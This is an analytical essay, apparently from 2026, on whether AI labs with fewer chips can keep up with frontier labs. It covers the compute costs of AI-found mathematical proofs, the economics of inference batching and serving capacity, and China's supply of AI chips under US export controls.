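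OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. This access could have inflated OpenAI's scores, although there was little sign of inflation in late 2025. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems in two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

Moonshot may also have cared less about mathematics. Of the 35 benchmarks it published with K3, 24 tested vision or agentic work, and scaling01 found that none of the 35 tested serious mathematics. In *Kimi K3*, Moonshot conceded at launch that the model "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Distillation could also contribute to a weakness in mathematics if it passes on common skills more easily than the ability to do research mathematics.

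### The heavy-compute modes that frontier labs sell

Frontier labs offer some customers versions of their models that use much more compute on each question, such as OpenAI's Pro models. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 0.5, 1.6 and 1.1 points above their base models. These gains are well within the index's margin of error and small compared with the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models. The index probably understates how much the extra compute helps on the hardest problems, because it averages many benchmarks, and most of them leave little room to improve.

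GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, solved six of the 48 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 when Epoch ran it through the web app and six when Epoch ran it through the programming interface. It solved four problems both times, including one that no other model had solved, so the second run added only two, for a total of eight. Extra compute did produce a new result, but a good part of the score depended on luck.

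A newer model can outscore an older heavy-compute mode without the extra compute. In July 2026, Moonshot's K3 scored 39% on Epoch's hard mathematics benchmark, three times the 13% that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored nine months earlier. Epoch has since revised the benchmark, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, so in hard mathematics Moonshot's ordinary model was about seven to nine months behind OpenAI's heavy-compute mode.

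### The compute behind the proofs of 2026

Research mathematics seems to be the field where a very large search is most likely to produce a result that a follower can't match. AI systems resolved many open problems in 2026. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts 32 of the 100 most-studied open problems as resolved since May, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Most of the proofs whose cost can be estimated were cheap. Binder had usable data on nine ordinary problems and estimated that finding a solution cost $110 in compute on average. Translating a solution into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, cost about $940 on average over 49 problems. He calls these estimates highly uncertain because the labs release relevant data inconsistently. They fit with OpenAI's statement in August that ten results on problems that had seen no progress for a decade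 each cost under $2,000 at the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI closely, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

Anthropic's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis the same month is in the same range. The hypothesis is that a function governing the distribution of prime numbers has all its zeros of a certain kind on one line. Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026) reports that the search used 31 million output tokens, which would cost $465 at Kimi K3's price.

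OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is the main exception. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached the answer 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens. Formalising the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

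OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes work in the "millions of dollars", Axios reported. Binder estimates $2.7 million, roughly 24,000 times his average for ordinary problems. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. The difference from Binder's figure is plausible, since list prices cover more than the cost of running the chips.

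A follower could probably run a search of this size. The agents wrote about 410,000 tokens per second on average, or 41 each. Binder estimates that the search took 6.5 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 per second, so the search would have needed at least 2,000 of them for 88 hours, and probably several times as many, because chips rarely run near their peak. The small cluster in the earlier example would take 15 days to write the search's 130 billion tokens, which would put the follower about 11 days behind. At Kimi K3's output price, the tokens would cost just under $2 million. These calculations leave out the text that the agents read, which would add to the cost, and assume that the follower stops serving customers for those 15 days.

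The shortage would hurt more at the start, when nobody knew which problem the agents could solve. OpenAI set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a million-dollar reward, and on a few others. After about 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations in some 50 hours, the company moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and had them start from the Euler result. More than half of the 300 billion tokens went to other problems. A lab with a tenth of the compute would have had to pick the right problem much earlier or try the problems one after another.

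A lab with little compute would also have needed OpenAI's model, an internal one that OpenAI called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and replaced partway through with a version that had trained for longer. Running a weaker model 10,000 times doesn't help if it can never find a key step. No one has published a run of an open-weight model on Navier–Stokes with a comparable budget, which would show whether the model or the search mattered more.

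It is harder to tell whether a lab with little compute could have produced the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026. He worked with internal Claude models and hasn't disclosed how much compute they used, an omission Grey Enlightenment complains about in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). The Lean proof is 17 million lines long, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Even at ten tokens a line, which is a guess, writing it out once would take 170 million tokens, or about $2,550 at K3's price. The search and the failed drafts must have taken far more.

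The proof required scarce expertise as well as compute. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints part of a letter in which Alpöge describes how he set out to combine two ideas found in a simplified setting and guided the work to the situation corresponding to that setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The letter's timeline starts on 6 October with a result that OpenAI had announced and ends on 16 November. A follower lab can read the same announcements, but it would also need such an expert and a model able to take over from them.

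The costs of these proofs vary so widely that the Navier–Stokes figures can't reliably be used to estimate the costs of OpenAI's later proofs on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces between particles, or on the exponent of matrix multiplication.

None of the proofs described here came from a Chinese lab or an open-weight model. The closest match for the Navier–Stokes result came from inside another frontier lab. On the day of the Riemann announcement, 73 days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger version of it. Because a follower's model can read a published proof, a lab would have to solve a different problem of similar difficulty to show the same ability.

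Open-weight models have produced striking cybersecurity demonstrations on small budgets. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. The model succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

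## What decides how many users a set of chips can serve?

The number of users a lab can serve depends on how many chips it has, the size of the model, the length of the text users send and the speed they expect. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates, for one model and one family of chips, that the same chips generate 40 times as much output from short prompts as from very long ones.

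The model is Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which in May 2026 was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. The chip is Nvidia's GB200, which data centres install in racks of 72 linked chips. One rack can perform 720 quadrillion low-precision (4-bit) operations per second. It has 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory mounted beside each chip, and can move 576 terabytes per second between that memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic.

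K2.6 has a trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. It is a mixture-of-experts model, with many specialised blocks of weights, and it uses only a few blocks, totalling about 32 billion weights, for any one token. Epoch AI's standard request, with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, is a little longer than the average request on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models.

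### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The chips handle a request in two stages. During prefill, the model processes the prompt, and because the whole text already exists, it can process all 8,000 tokens in parallel. For each token, it computes numbers that it will use when processing later tokens, and stores them in the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would process the entire text again for every new token. K2.6's cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for this prompt.

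During decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, so 1,000 tokens take 1,000 passes. In every pass, the chips read the weights and each request's KV cache from memory.

Both stages require arithmetic and the movement of data, and the chips can do the two at the same time. Epoch AI therefore takes the time for a stage to be whichever is longer:

time = max(compute time, bandwidth time)

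Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. Each token needs one multiplication and one addition for each of the 32 billion active weights, or 64 billion operations. An 8,000-token request therefore needs 512 trillion operations, which the rack performs in 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step that compares each token with the others in the text, raises the total to about 1 millisecond per request. Memory takes far less time per request, because the chips read the weights once for all the requests they are processing. That read takes 0.9 milliseconds, and saving each request's cache adds a tiny fraction of a millisecond.

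Decode is the other way round. Reading 500 gigabytes takes 0.868 milliseconds, so 1,000 passes spend 868 milliseconds just fetching weights. Reading one request's KV cache adds about 0.5 milliseconds over the whole answer, and its arithmetic takes only about 0.3. A rack that wrote one answer at a time would leave its arithmetic circuits idle almost throughout. (With very few requests it could skip the experts that nobody needs, but above roughly 100 requests it has to fetch nearly all of them.)

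### Why providers handle hundreds of requests together

Fetching the weights takes 868 milliseconds whether there is one request or 500, so providers group requests into batches that share each fetch.

They can also put the idle arithmetic circuits to use. While the rack waits for memory during decode, it can work on the prompts of the next batch. This technique is called chunked prefill, because it cuts long prompts into pieces that fit into the gaps. Once the two stages overlap, the time to complete a batch of B requests is the longer of these totals, in milliseconds:

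arithmetic: 1.5 × B

memory: 869 + 0.5 × B

With a small batch, memory traffic takes longer than arithmetic. Each additional request adds 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic but only 0.5 milliseconds of memory traffic, so the gap shrinks by 1 millisecond per request and closes at a batch size of about 870. Beyond that point, each extra request proportionally increases the time the batch takes, and the rack's total output stops rising. The threshold is uncertain because Epoch AI allows 0.5 milliseconds for decode arithmetic here but calculates 0.3 elsewhere. With 0.3, the gap would close at nearly 1,100 requests.

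Putting other batch sizes into the same formulas gives the trade between the speed each user gets and the output of the whole rack.

| Requests in the batch | Time per batch (seconds) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 935 | 374,000 |
| 870 | 1.31 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 2.61 | 380 | 667,000 |

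Cutting the batch from 870 to 100 would give each user about 40% more speed but reduce total output by 84%. Doubling the batch from 870 to 1,740 would halve each user's speed without increasing total output. Without chunked prefill, the batch of 870 would take 2.2 seconds instead of 1.3.

### Speculative decoding and the losses of real hardware

Speculative decoding reduces how often the chips have to fetch the weights. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. It can process them together because they already exist, like the tokens in a prompt. It keeps the tokens that match its own predictions, and each one saves a pass. Many newer models have extra modules that predict these tokens, so they don't need a separate draft model.

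Epoch AI estimates that the best versions of speculative decoding, which guesses upcoming tokens, triple decode speed at a given batch size. The speedup for the whole service is closer to 1.6 to 2 times, because the technique doesn't speed up prefill. It also helps only while memory is the limit. On a rack that already has a full batch, extra guesses only add arithmetic, so speculative decoding lowers the batch size at which output stops rising.

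Real racks don't reach their rated speeds. To measure the shortfall, Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, a public collection of serving experiments by SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, the chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data.

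After this correction, Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens per second for the standard request. The best batch size also changes. With those two efficiencies, the arithmetic and memory totals would be equal at about 4,500 requests instead of 870, and speculative decoding would bring that number back down to several hundred.

### What a faster answer costs

SemiAnalysis has measured the tradeoff between speed and output on GB200 racks. Its *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X* gives the figures at 50 tokens per second, and its comparison with an older Nvidia chip gives the other three points.

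| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for each chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13,143 | $0.04 |
| 64 | 8,980 | $0.06 |
| 103 | 1,545 | $0.33 |
| 141 | 733 | $0.70 |

Making the answer 2.8 times faster cuts each chip's output by a factor of 18. This is a much steeper fall than Epoch AI's ideal formulas give, probably in part because of fixed delays. At 141 tokens per second, a token has to arrive every 7 milliseconds. If a fixed delay takes up 5 of those, only 2 remain for useful work, compared with 15 at the slower speed.

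The measurements also suggest that Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 tokens per second is optimistic. At 13,143 tokens per chip, a rack would produce about 946,000 tokens per second, more than the formulas allow even on perfect hardware. SemiAnalysis's figure therefore presumably includes prompt tokens, which outnumber output tokens eight to one in these tests. In that case the rack produces about 105,000 output tokens per second, roughly a quarter of the estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges that its uncorrected formulas overestimated the experimental results fivefold on average, though by less at high output. It also acknowledges that the highest-output tests of these Kimi models used systems much smaller than a full rack.

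Epoch AI treats 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed that users will accept. In its spot checks, Moonshot's own service for K2.6 ran at about that speed, as did GPT-5.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 50 to 60. A provider that runs short of chips can normally serve more users by slowing the service for each of them, but Moonshot had little room left to slow K2.6 further.

### Longer prompts and agents

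An agent that writes software sends much longer prompts than someone asking a question, because its prompts include the code and a record of its earlier steps. Epoch AI uses 25,000 tokens as a typical length for such requests, about three times the standard prompt. The arithmetic on the weights and the memory traffic therefore both roughly triple. But attention compares every token with the others, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the length, in this case about tenfold.

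Arithmetic therefore becomes the limit with far fewer requests. In the formulas above, each extra request added 1 millisecond more to arithmetic time than to memory time, so 870 requests were needed to offset the 869 milliseconds spent fetching weights. With 25,000 tokens of context, the difference is nearly 7 milliseconds per request, and the rack reaches its maximum output with only about 130 requests.

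A rack's maximum output also falls as prompts get longer. Epoch AI's estimates for the world's 48,000 GB200 and newer GB300 racks work out to an average of about 417,000 tokens per second per rack with 8,000-token prompts. The average is 125,000 with 25,000-token prompts and 10,400 with 128,000-token prompts, a length that coding sessions easily reach.

These estimates assume that no request reuses earlier computation. But an agent resends nearly the same history at each step, and a provider that has kept the KV cache can skip most of the prefill. SemiAnalysis describes real traffic as "multi-turn, long context, high prefill reuse". Epoch AI's figures for long prompts therefore probably understate a well-run service's capacity to serve agents.

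Capacity then depends more on memory, which has to hold the caches and feed them to the chips. At K2.6's 35 kilobytes per token, a session of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 gigabytes. With the weights loaded, a GB200 rack has room for around 2,900 of these sessions, including those where the agent is waiting for a program to finish. Providers can move idle caches to slower and cheaper memory, and some newer models store much less per token.

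Artificial Analysis replays the recorded work of real coding agents on a system to find how many it can run at once at acceptable speeds, per megawatt of power. Nvidia's GB300 performed about 20 times better on this benchmark than the older Hopper generation, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. Faster memory can't explain a gain of that size, because each GB300 moves 8 terabytes per second, only 1.7 times the 4.8 terabytes of the H200, a Hopper chip. Most of the difference probably comes from more arithmetic capacity, newer software and the fast links that let 72 chips work on one model.

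### How many chips 100,000 engineers would need

Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple software engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At Kimi K2.6's prices, with typical agent prompts, that buys about 25 million output tokens. Serving 100,000 engineers at that rate would require 2.5 trillion output tokens a day, or about 29 million per second if spread evenly over 24 hours.

| Length of prompt (tokens) | Output per rack (tokens per second) | Racks needed | Chips needed |
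|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 417,000 | 70 | 5,000 |
| 25,000 | 125,000 | 230 | 17,000 |
| 128,000 | 10,400 | 2,800 | 200,000 |

The middle row is the most realistic for coding agents. But if the engineers did all their work in eight hours, the provider would need three times as many chips, about 50,000.

The assumption about use matters just as much. Few engineers are likely to reach the $300 ceiling every day. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. At that rate, 100,000 engineers would need only 1.2 million tokens per second, or nine racks if prompts are 25,000 tokens long. A follower with enough chips to serve customers at the rate Meta's staff used AI could still fall far short if those customers began to use as much as Apple allows.

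SemiAnalysis' measurements would raise all these numbers. If a rack produces a quarter of the output Epoch AI estimates, the estimate of 230 racks rises to more than 900.

### A model too large for one server

The chips' memory capacity is a separate limit from how fast they can calculate and read memory. A large model's weights alone can exceed that capacity.

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so a standard server with eight of them has about 1.13 terabytes. That is too little for K3's weights, even with no room set aside for the KV cache. A GB200 rack has enough memory for more than nine copies of the weights.

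Two H200 servers together have 2.26 terabytes of memory, which leaves about 860 gigabytes for caches. If K3 stored as much per token as K2.6, that would be enough for around 190 sessions of 128,000 tokens.

Speed would be the harder problem. The 16 chips can read 76.8 terabytes per second, so at full speed they can read all the weights once in 18 milliseconds. At the 30% efficiency that Epoch AI found, this takes 61 milliseconds, and each user gets about 16 tokens per second, less than half the acceptable minimum. Speculative decoding could raise this to nearly 50 tokens per second if it worked as well as in the best cases and the link between the two servers caused no further delay. At the same 30% efficiency, the GB200 rack reads the weights in 8 milliseconds. A provider with H200s can increase speed by spreading K3 over more servers, but it then depends even more on the connections between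 them.

The number of chips is therefore a poor guide to serving capacity. Sixteen H200s can serve K3, though not well, if they are in one place, but they can't realistically serve it if they are split between two data centres.

### World supply and demand

Epoch AI applied its corrected model to the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. If they ran only Kimi K2.6, these chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. They made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the total for all chips would be higher. But labs use many of their chips for training and research. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) conservatively assumed that only 20% of computing power serves paying users.

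Li and Bye counted supply in agents instead of tokens. They started from projected shipments of HBM, because a shortage of this memory limits AI chip production. They concluded that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough of today's strongest agents, working nonstop, to match the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could match the hours of about 8 billion. The choice of model therefore changes the estimate more than tenfold, which supports Graylin's objection to Heim. However, an hour of a weaker agent's work is worth less, and nobody has a reliable way to convert it into hours of a stronger agent's work.

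Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, probably including prompts, which Epoch AI converts to about 130 million output tokens per second. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at around 5 billion tokens per second, also probably including prompts. If prompt tokens outnumber output tokens eight to one, total demand is under 600 million output tokens per second, which the chips could easily handle with short and medium prompts.

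A second estimate starts from software engineers, the heaviest users. The world has about 30 million of them, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI daily. If all the daily users consumed tokens at the rates of Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. If their prompts were very long, the chips could meet only the lower part of that range.

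The greater worry is that demand may outgrow supply. Epoch AI projects that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size will grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.3-fold yearly growth it finds in total AI computing power since 2022. The number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, has been growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, demand from engineers with 25,000-token prompts would overtake supply within five months if it started at the top of the range, and after a little over three years if it started at the bottom.

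Epoch AI notes that token counts are a loose measure of demand for large models. Much of the growth in tokens could come from small models that need far less hardware per token, and price cuts have encouraged people to use more. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Anthropic had already reduced quotas at peak hours and rewarded customers for off-peak use. A follower that needs to rent chips would bid for them in the same market.

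Supply may also be growing faster than Epoch AI projected in May. In November 2026, Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold. The higher figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Growth of 4.6 times a year is still less than half the growth in demand. In the example of the engineers, it would delay the shortage from five months to six at the top of the range, and from three years to more than four at the bottom.

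## How much inference hardware do Chinese labs have?

By about the start of 2026, Chinese companies had access to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. One H100-equivalent is the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The total is about a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. It covers the whole country, not just the AI labs, and many of the chips are used for training and research. If Chinese companies use a fifth of this computing power to serve paying users, the share Li and Bye assumed for the world, that comes to about 560,000 H100-equivalents.

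Because the unit measures only arithmetic, it understates what some of China's chips can do in inference.

### Weak for training, less weak for inference

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to do arithmetic and exchange results over a network, so chips with slow arithmetic or slow links are poorly suited to it. Decode, the stage of inference that generates output token by token, depends more on memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth across chip generations, so old or restricted chips lag less in bandwidth than in arithmetic speed.

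On paper, Nvidia's B300 has 3.8 times the arithmetic speed of the older H200 but only 1.7 times its memory bandwidth. It has 5 times the arithmetic speed and 2.5 times the memory bandwidth of the Ascend 910C, the best AI chip the Chinese company Huawei made in 2025. The table adds the other chips that matter for China and gives arithmetic speed relative to the H100.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
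|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4.0 |

The gap shrinks further when measured per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT, Huawei's newest chip, costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 gives 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips give the same bandwidth per dollar.

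Huawei's chips perform worse than their specifications suggest because its software gets less out of them than Nvidia's does out of its own chips. Somala reported that DeepSeek's engineers got about 60% of an H100's inference performance out of a 910C, although the chip has 77% of the H100's arithmetic speed and nearly all of its bandwidth. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

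### Rules aimed at training

The first US controls, in October 2022, barred the sale to China of chips at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, using limits on arithmetic speed and the speed of links between chips. Both speeds matter most for training. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had nearly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links. Chinese customers bought around 120,000 of each before the US government extended the controls to both chips in October 2023.

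The 2023 rules were meant to slow training and limited arithmetic speed much more strictly, so Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth than an H100. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped sales in April 2025. Those chips equal only about 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed but nearly 1.8 million by memory bandwidth, so the rules still let Chinese buyers build up a large stock of inference hardware.

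Somala used this to argue for a ban in 2025, noting that the H20 could produce 20% more tokens per second than the H100 at its peak and had a 25% shorter delay between tokens with small batches. His main argument was that old chips remain useful for inference much longer than for training, so every month without a ban would add to a stock that Chinese companies could use for years. By the time sales stopped, most of that stock was probably already in China. The ban also gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to smuggle chips, as ChinaTalk notes.

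The US later allowed H20 sales to China again, but this time China kept the chip out. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, Chris McGuire wrote that the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. What happened to the H200 makes that harder to believe.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell H200s to China, and in January 2026 it began to review export applications case by case. The arrangement routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029.

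Very few Nvidia H200 chips arrived. US officials approved sales to ten Chinese companies and cleared ByteDance and Tencent for up to 100,000 chips each, but in July the head of US export controls told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first known batches reached the mainland in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers.

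Two unnamed people told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's import approval (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). If the figure is right, the stockpile has about two thirds as much computing power as the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

The figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, however. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server had cost around 2 million yuan in China, a little under $40,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would have bought about 60,000 chips, and at half the price about 125,000. The sources may have exaggerated, or many of the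 chips may have reached Hong Kong through sales that Nvidia didn't count as Chinese.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Kress also said Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Some H200s had arrived by December 2026, probably a few tens of thousands, since several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. In July, Chinese officials had told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training but should put Chinese processors first for inference. Chinese government policy, as well as US policy, therefore limits a Chinese lab that is short of chips to serve its customers.

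Nvidia can still sell weaker products to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is twice the number of chips Huawei will make in 2026. A related card, the RTX Pro 6000, has about the same speed and bandwidth as Huawei's 950PR, so cards of this kind suit prefill better than decode. The US or Chinese government could still stop the sale before the cards are delivered.

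### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk reached its national total by adding up four sources of computing power. Each estimate is a median with a 90% range.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, inferred from the computing power needed to train and serve Chinese models, was also about 2.8 million. The two researchers compared results only after finishing, which is somewhat reassuring, but with ranges this wide, two methods can agree partly by luck.

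Smuggling is the hardest of the domestic sources to estimate. For 2024, ChinaTalk used an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it ran a simulation that drew random values for each uncertain quantity 200,000 times, and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The same simulation had given 240,000 before news broke of a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, so one criminal case raised the estimate by 30%. Nobody knows how many other cases remain undiscovered.

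Street prices suggest that smugglers can't keep up with demand. By late October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year before, and a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million. Buyers of smuggled servers also can't count on Nvidia to repair them.

### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. Each Ascend is much weaker, so this comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, or just under 4% of Nvidia's total. The upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6%. McGuire, using assumed production numbers, also got about 4% in his aggressive scenario and under 3% in his middle one. The gap is similar in both analyses even though estimates of Huawei's past production vary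 widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 chips, while Epoch AI now estimates 800,000.

Epoch AI based its estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because that is what Huawei lacks most. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies, which is difficult, and the established producers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The US government put HBM under export controls in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the rule took effect, and much of Huawei's production has relied on them. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

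| Huawei chip, 2026 | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese-made, slower than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Half of these chips use no HBM. Huawei fitted the 950PR with slower memory, which China can make in quantity, and designed it for prefill, where memory bandwidth matters less. It keeps the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. It derived them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's memory.

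The split by memory type limits how much the bandwidth argument helps Huawei. Multiplying the units in the table by each chip's bandwidth gives the equivalent of about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's output measured in the same way. That is higher than 4%, but Nvidia's output this year is still nearly twenty times Huawei's.

The prospects are poorer without foreign memory. Epoch AI modelled production through 2028 using only HBM from two Chinese makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. It used SemiAnalysis' estimate that CXMT will start 100,000 wafers of HBM a month by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. It also assumed that Huawei's share of CXMT's output would fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output, or about 3%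 measured by bandwidth.

The gap comes mostly from memory supply in 2026, but by 2028 computing power per gigabyte matters almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 its advantage in memory falls to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times as its chips improve faster. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

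### Live traffic on Huawei chips

DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were already handling large-scale user traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, and it published the code it uses to run them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In the company's measurements, with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, a typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens per second (凤凰网, *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码*, 2026). That speed is almost four times the 35 tokens per second that Epoch AI treats as the slowest acceptable.

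The speed depends heavily on reusing cached prompt tokens. On average, 97% of each prompt was already in the cache, so a chip that can process about 26,000 new prompt tokens per second could get through some 930,000, counting cached ones. Such a high cached share is typical of agents. A service whose users sent long new documents would process far fewer tokens per second.

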